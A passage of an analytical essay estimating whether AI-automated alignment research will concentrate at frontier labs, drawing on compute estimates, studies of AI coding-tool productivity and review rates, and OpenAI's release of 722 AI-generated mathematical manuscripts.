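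The formula assumes that both sides are equally skilled, have equally good models and benefit equally from them. It also assumes that more compute always produces more research, however few people there are to check it.

### What the labs and outsiders spend

The labs' total compute is fairly well known. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and thinks Anthropic probably had over a million at the end of 2025. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), these estimates combine research and development with inference, so they include the compute used to answer customers' questions. Separate figures for research are rare. Epoch AI could take research spending for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market filings, but it had to estimate OpenAI's.

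The share of compute that goes to safety is much less certain. Anthropic said that safety used about 6% of its research compute, but that figure covers one week in July 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical model of a lab's choices, uses a reference case with 5% of all compute for safety research, 50% for capability research and 45% for customers. If research also took 55% of Anthropic's compute, safety would get 3.3% of the total, or about 33,000 H100s out of a million. That would be enough to run more than 8,000 research projects at once with four processors each, the number Hao and colleagues found in the median foundation model paper. But much of that compute presumably goes into training and testing models, and no lab has said how much inference compute its alignment agents use.

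Nobody has added up what outsiders spend either. If the labs' 90 researchers used 95% of the compute, as assumed, and the 530 outsiders used the rest, each lab researcher would use about 112 times as much as an outsider on average. At the assumed share of 80%, the ratio would be about 24.

Either ratio is possible. The median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. If alignment researchers at all the labs did the same, each outsider would spend about $1,300 a year in the 95% case and $6,400 in the 80% case. OpenAI's donation of product access to MATS was worth about $1,000 per fellow, and Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 of model use for one paper. So the 95% case roughly describes outsiders who use a chatbot and a coding tool, and the 80% case describes outsiders who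 each run two agent projects a year. If the labs ran large fleets of agents, their share would rise above 95%.

### How much research compute buys

The weight *w* is the hardest input to estimate, but two studies of other kinds of work give a rough idea of its size.

The first comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that gave them unlimited access to AI coding tools. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Each developer's output of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose about 1.7-fold. In the formula, a twentyfold increase in compute per person that yields 1.7 times the output implies a *w* of about 0.18. The true value could be higher, because the figures leave out spending on a second tool, Cursor, which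 the company was phasing out. It could also be lower, because some of the gain must be due to improvements in the models over those months.

The second study, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), extracted the processors reported in papers from three language-processing conferences. In 2020–2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. On average, each had roughly 21 to 36 times the computing capability of the other papers and 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations, which implies a *w* between 0.1 and 0.2. Citations are a poor measure of output, and these processors mostly ran experiments designed by people rather than agents.

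A *w* of about 0.2 would give the labs 24% to 30% of output in the two cases where they hold most of the compute. In both studies, people still directed the work, so *w* should rise if agents begin to choose their own experiments well. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of its research that Claude "leads" describes who does the tasks, not how much more research the company would get from more compute, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of *w*.

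The weight *w* probably also differs between subjects, because agents do best where a program can score each attempt. Suppose *w* reached 0.8 in a fifth of the field and stayed at 0.1 in the rest. With 95% of the compute, the labs would produce 88% of the first part and 21% of the second. If the two parts kept their relative sizes, the labs' overall share would be about 35%.

### The case for concentration

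The labs' compute is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute has tripled each year, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold annually. If the labs held 80% of alignment compute today and tripled theirs every year while outsiders only doubled theirs, the labs' share would reach 95% in about four years. Hao and colleagues already see "the growing resource gap between private and academic institutions" in work on foundation models, where industry dominates the projects with the most processing power.

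A lab can also direct a large amount of compute at one question at short notice. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had started after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which quotes him, puts the cost in the millions of dollars. For comparison, METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2024.

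The labs also have earlier access to better models. OpenAI's mathematical model was still unreleased in late November, almost three months after the announcement. During that time only the company's staff could use it, whatever outsiders' budgets were. In the projection, a better model has the same effect as extra compute. If the labs' models did twice as much research per unit of compute, 80% of the compute would count as 89%, and the labs' share at *w* = 0.5 would rise from 45% to 54%.

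Secrecy adds to the advantage because lab employees can read outsiders' papers, while outsiders can't read a lab's unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes OpenAI's model as turning out proofs "behind closed doors" for weeks before the company published them. Other groups could have wasted those weeks on problems the model had already solved. If labs produced 64% of alignment research but published only half of theirs, they would account for 47% of the public work, and outsiders would underestimate how concentrated the field had become.

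Chen and colleagues, who work with the labs' agents, caution that researchers at frontier labs may have "greater incentives, resources, and time to develop stronger ideas" than the 28 people in their comparison.

### The case against concentration

Many results are cheap to produce. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that the tokens (units of text) needed to find all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at the public prices of an earlier model. Willison (2026) read the figure as the cost per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. A university group could afford even $2,000 per problem. Agent projects can cost much more, though, and Willison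 cites $100,000 in tokens for Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography.

Outsiders can also use most of the same models. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. If 1% of them used it for alignment research, those 1,000 people would outnumber all 530 outsiders in the projection. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud providers, and a nonprofit with enough money could do the same.

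Epoch AI's 2026 estimate put open models about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap matters little for research that can wait, and outsiders can study an open model's internals without needing anyone's permission. But the estimate counts from a model's release, and the lab's staff use the model before then. If they get it three months early, outsiders working with open models are about seven months behind them. The delay matters most for research meant to find a problem before a lab deploys its next model.

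Falling prices don't necessarily reduce concentration. If the price of running a model halves for everyone, frontier developers and outsiders can each run twice as many agents, so outsiders produce more research but not a larger share of it. Cheaper models don't guarantee lower spending either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months because developers used the tools much more.

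The labs' own priorities may limit their share more than prices do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* emphasises that compute used for safety cannot also serve customers or advance the company's models. A lab under commercial pressure could cut its alignment agents without reducing its total compute. If all the labs halved their alignment compute from the 95% case, their share of output at *w* = 0.5 would fall from 64% to 56%.

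The case against concentration is strongest for research that costs a few thousand dollars and works on a public model, and weakest for research that needs an unreleased model or millions of dollars of compute. Which kind matters more will depend on whether the dangerous behaviour of future models also appears in models that outsiders can use.

### The limit set by human checking

If nobody has time to check agents' work, running more agents adds little. He and colleagues measured this effect in software development at one company, where the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026 AI was writing about 90% of pull requests, and the total was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. But the number of developers reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review.

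| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Based on these percentages, the number of changes that received comments from a human reviewer grew about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), close to the growth in reviewers and far below the growth in code. Counting only properly reviewed work removes most of the apparent gain.

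Code quality did not clearly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed was stable, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a bug fix soon afterwards. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and do not assess how easy the code will be to maintain. An error in alignment research could stay hidden longer than a bug, because the research may concern a situation that has not yet arisen.

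AI developers show a similar pattern in their public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, and a slightly smaller share of those with some. For "fleet operators", apparently users who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so some of these people already worked with little review.

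In the projection, a limit on checking would bring the labs' share of output back towards their share of researchers. If each researcher could properly check ten results a year, the labs' 90 researchers could check 900 and the 530 outsiders 5,300. Even if agents on both sides produced tens of thousands of results, the labs would have only 15% of the checked ones.

That assumes each side checks its own work. If outsiders spent half their time checking the labs' results, the labs would have 3,550 of the 6,200 checked results, or 57%. A lab could therefore increase its share by publishing a lot of unchecked work that others felt obliged to read, which would leave outsiders less time for their own.

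Labs could also hire more reviewers or have AI do more of the checking. Automated review would raise the limit, and labs would probably benefit most because they have the strongest models. But it only helps if the reviewing model catches mistakes that the researching model makes.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, almost all of them the work of one unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's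 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Work on the Navier–Stokes problem had taken a large number of agents.

Checking the papers took longer than writing them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. At release, only 127 of the solved problems came with formal proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one by late November. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the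 rest to contain serious errors.

A formally verified proof can still fail to credit earlier work or be of little use to anyone. OpenAI's ten August results came with Lean versions, yet Scientific American reported that experts spent days on the nearly 250-page paper before finding that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without proper credit. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

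A release of alignment research the size of OpenAI's mathematical one would make paper counts almost meaningless. The three largest labs appear on at most 232 (10%) of about 2,300 safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. The table adds such a hypothetical release and counts it in several ways.

| What counts as one paper | Papers added | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Each manuscript | 722 | 32% |
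| Each family of related results | 372 | 23% |
| Each manuscript that a specialist finds relevant | 168 | 16% |
| Each problem with a formal proof at release | 127 | 15% |
| The whole release | 1 | 10% |

The third row extrapolates from the findings of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who read 30 of the manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The 30 manuscripts were not a random sample, so 168 is only a rough guess.

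Paper counts have worked as a crude measure because each paper takes months of work. The median foundation model project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted about four months and involved four people. Once a paper takes three hours of computing, the count mostly reflects how many problems a company poses and how many of the answers it releases. OpenAI could give its model another 4,000 problems and perhaps publish hundreds more manuscripts without hiring anyone. It has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how selective the release was.

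The usual rules for dividing credit also stop working when a paper has no human authors. Fractional counting can't be applied, because it divides a paper among its human authors. Lead attribution gives all the credit to the company that ran the model, but if a university had run the same model on the same problem, the university would get all the credit.

Conferences would still limit the number of papers if they accepted a fixed proportion of submissions on merit, but their reviewers face the same shortage of time. Counting only verified results would help in mathematics, but alignment has no equivalent of Lean, so someone would have to judge which results had held up, perhaps by tracing which methods developers and other researchers had adopted.
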